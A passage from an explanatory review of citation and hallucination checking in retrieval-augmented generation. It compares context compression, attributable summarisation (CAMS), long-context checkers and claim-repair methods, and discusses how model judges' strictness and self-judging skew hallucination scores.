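### Selected text compared with the full text

The same experiment directly compares unsupported claims with and without compression. The methods that copy whole sentences and record their sources do not have the search problem.

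Compared with using the full text, extracting about a quarter of it hardly changed the share of unsupported claims on ASQA (from 44% to 46%) and lowered it on QASPER (from 53% to 48%). Reranking lowered it by 8 points on ASQA but raised it by 6 on QASPER. Mody did not test these differences for statistical significance.

QASPER's inputs are several times longer than ASQA's, so shortening them could help more. But unsupported claims did not fall steadily as the inputs got shorter. On QASPER, keeping half of each paper raised the share of unsupported claims to 59%, while keeping a tenth lowered it to 44%. On ASQA, keeping a tenth raised it to 52%.

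Part of the difference may arise because the reader cited whole passages or paragraphs from the full text but only single sentences after extraction, and a single sentence is less likely to support a claim alone. However, the entailment model read at most 512 tokens at a time, so it may have missed support in long evidence and made the full text look worse. A claim with a wrong citation also counts as unsupported even if another passage supports it, so these rates include citation errors as well as hallucinations.

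Shorter text also reduced the share of expected answers found on ASQA, from 34% with the full text to 26% with extraction and 25% with reranking. RECOMP's summaries were less than a third as long as the extracted sentences and kept more of the answers (29%), but users could not trace the summaries.

### Keeping source links in a summary

A summary can keep its links if the system records them before it writes anything. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, describes a system called CAMS that does this for summaries of several documents:

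1. A model splits each document into single claims and copies out a quotation for each one.
2. A program finds the quotation in the document and records its position. If it cannot find a close enough match, it drops the claim.
3. The system merges claims that mean the same thing, keeps the positions of all of them and marks claims that contradict each other.
4. A model writes the summary from a selection of these claims and ends each sentence with their identifiers, which the program turns back into positions.
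5. An entailment model checks each sentence against the text it cites. The system tries to repair sentences that fail and drops any that still fail.

Every sentence in the summary therefore leads to a specific place in a source, however badly the models perform, but the source may not support the sentence. The first model might attach the quotation "carried passengers from March 2001" to the wrong tram line, or the system might merge two claims that differ slightly. The user could still discover the mistake by checking the sentence against that place in the source.

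On a set of news articles, CAMS had a citation precision of 84%, compared with 76% for a method that selects source text before writing and 59% for a model that cites whole passages. Human annotators judged 89% of CAMS's claims fully supported, compared with 82% and 68% for the other two. Checking a claim took them 31 seconds with whole-passage citations, 14 seconds with the method that selects text first, and 9 seconds with CAMS, so most of the reduction came from citing shorter pieces of text.

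CAMS also did better when sources disagreed, reporting both sides and attributing each to a source in 61% of cases. The model with whole-passage citations did so in 18% of cases and usually gave a single value instead.

The system costs about eight times as much as a single model call and adds 65 seconds per summary. It saves a person 22 seconds on each claim they check, so checking three claims in a summary makes up for the delay.

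Recording the links early did little to improve accuracy. When Guan had the system write first and add citations afterwards, precision was still 79%, but 11% of the sentences had no citation.

Guan tested CAMS as a summariser, not as a compressor in a RAG system, where the reader model would also have to copy the right identifiers from the summary into its answer. *LMLineage* (2026), which traces sentences through an AI agent's work, points out that citations written by a model can be unfaithful. *GenProve* (2026) labels each link between an answer and its sources as quotation, compression or inference, so a user could check the inferences most closely.

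### Checking against the full document

A checker that compares answers with the original text must be able to process all of that text. Small, fast checkers often accept only about 8,000 tokens, while a contract can run to 30,000. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) extended a small checker's limit to 32,000 tokens. The checker labels each word of an answer as supported or not, and takes about 32 milliseconds to process 16,000 tokens.

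They tested it on 337 answers about stories, articles and government reports averaging 17,500 tokens, with errors planted in half of the answers. The long checker found 55% of the hallucinated material, and an 8,000-token checker found 6%. The researchers' explanation is that the short checker lacked the relevant evidence. Missing evidence would more easily explain false alarms than missed errors, so the 6% may partly reflect how the test cut the input.

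Even the long checker missed nearly half of the planted errors. Its F1 score of 0.50 implies a precision of about 0.46, so more than half of what it flagged was not a planted error. On short documents, it was slightly worse than an existing 8,000-token checker at deciding whether an answer contained a hallucination (an F1 of 77.0% compared with 79.2%). Ten ordinary retrieved passages fit within 8,000 tokens, so a long checker is mainly useful for whole documents.

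### Repairing unsupported claims

Once a checker has flagged a claim, the system can delete it, replace it with text from the source or rewrite it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared these options on 916 answers that a detector had flagged. The model Qwen2.5 32B checked each claim against the full source, and the system repaired any claim with an estimated probability of support below 0.5. If a replacement or rewrite failed a second check, the system could delete the claim instead.

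One answer included the claim that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible 15-year prison term but not the arrest date. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it produced "She could face 15 years in prison".

Three models then judged whether the answers still contained any hallucination. The last three columns show the fall in percentage points after each kind of repair:

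| Judge | Judged hallucinated before repair | After deleting | After replacing with source text | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93.6% | 39.2 | 31.7 | 28.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 26.1 | 22.3 | 20.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, but the measured benefit of rewriting the same answers ranged from 1.5 to 28.4 points depending on the judge. Gemma judged almost every answer hallucinated both before and after repair, so its scores could hardly show an improvement. Human annotators had found no hallucination in 176 of the 916 answers, but Qwen flagged 74% of those 176 as hallucinated, Llama 78% and Gemma 98%.

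The checker that selected claims for repair was also too strict. It caught 86% of the claims that overlapped with an error marked by the annotators, but only 40% of the claims it flagged overlapped with one. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the answers the annotators considered error-free. Some of those edits may have removed errors the annotators missed, but others probably damaged good answers.

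Deletion scores best partly because it leaves less text to criticise. It kept 64% of the text, compared with 80% for rewriting. But keeping more text is not always better. In one case, the system replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's ambience with a sentence from the source about its menu. The new sentence was supported but no longer made the same point.

### How far to trust automatic scores

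A hallucination rate from a model judge depends on the judge's strictness as well as on the answers. In the repair study, the same method reduced hallucination most under every judge, and RECOMP's citations scored much worse against the sources under both of Mody's entailment models. These rankings are more reliable than any single figure. A claim that summarising cuts hallucination by 28 points means little unless it names the judge and gives the judge's error rate on human-labelled answers.

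Scores are also likely to be inflated when the same model helps build the system and judges it. Qwen2.5 32B selected the claims for repair, and the measured improvement was largest when it was also the judge. Gao, Yen and colleagues found a similar effect when they generated four answers per question and kept the one with the best automatic citation recall. On ASQA, this raised the automatic score by 8.6 points but the score from human annotators by only 4.6. Guan used a separate model for the final scoring, which lowered CAMS's measured citation precision from 88% to 84%.
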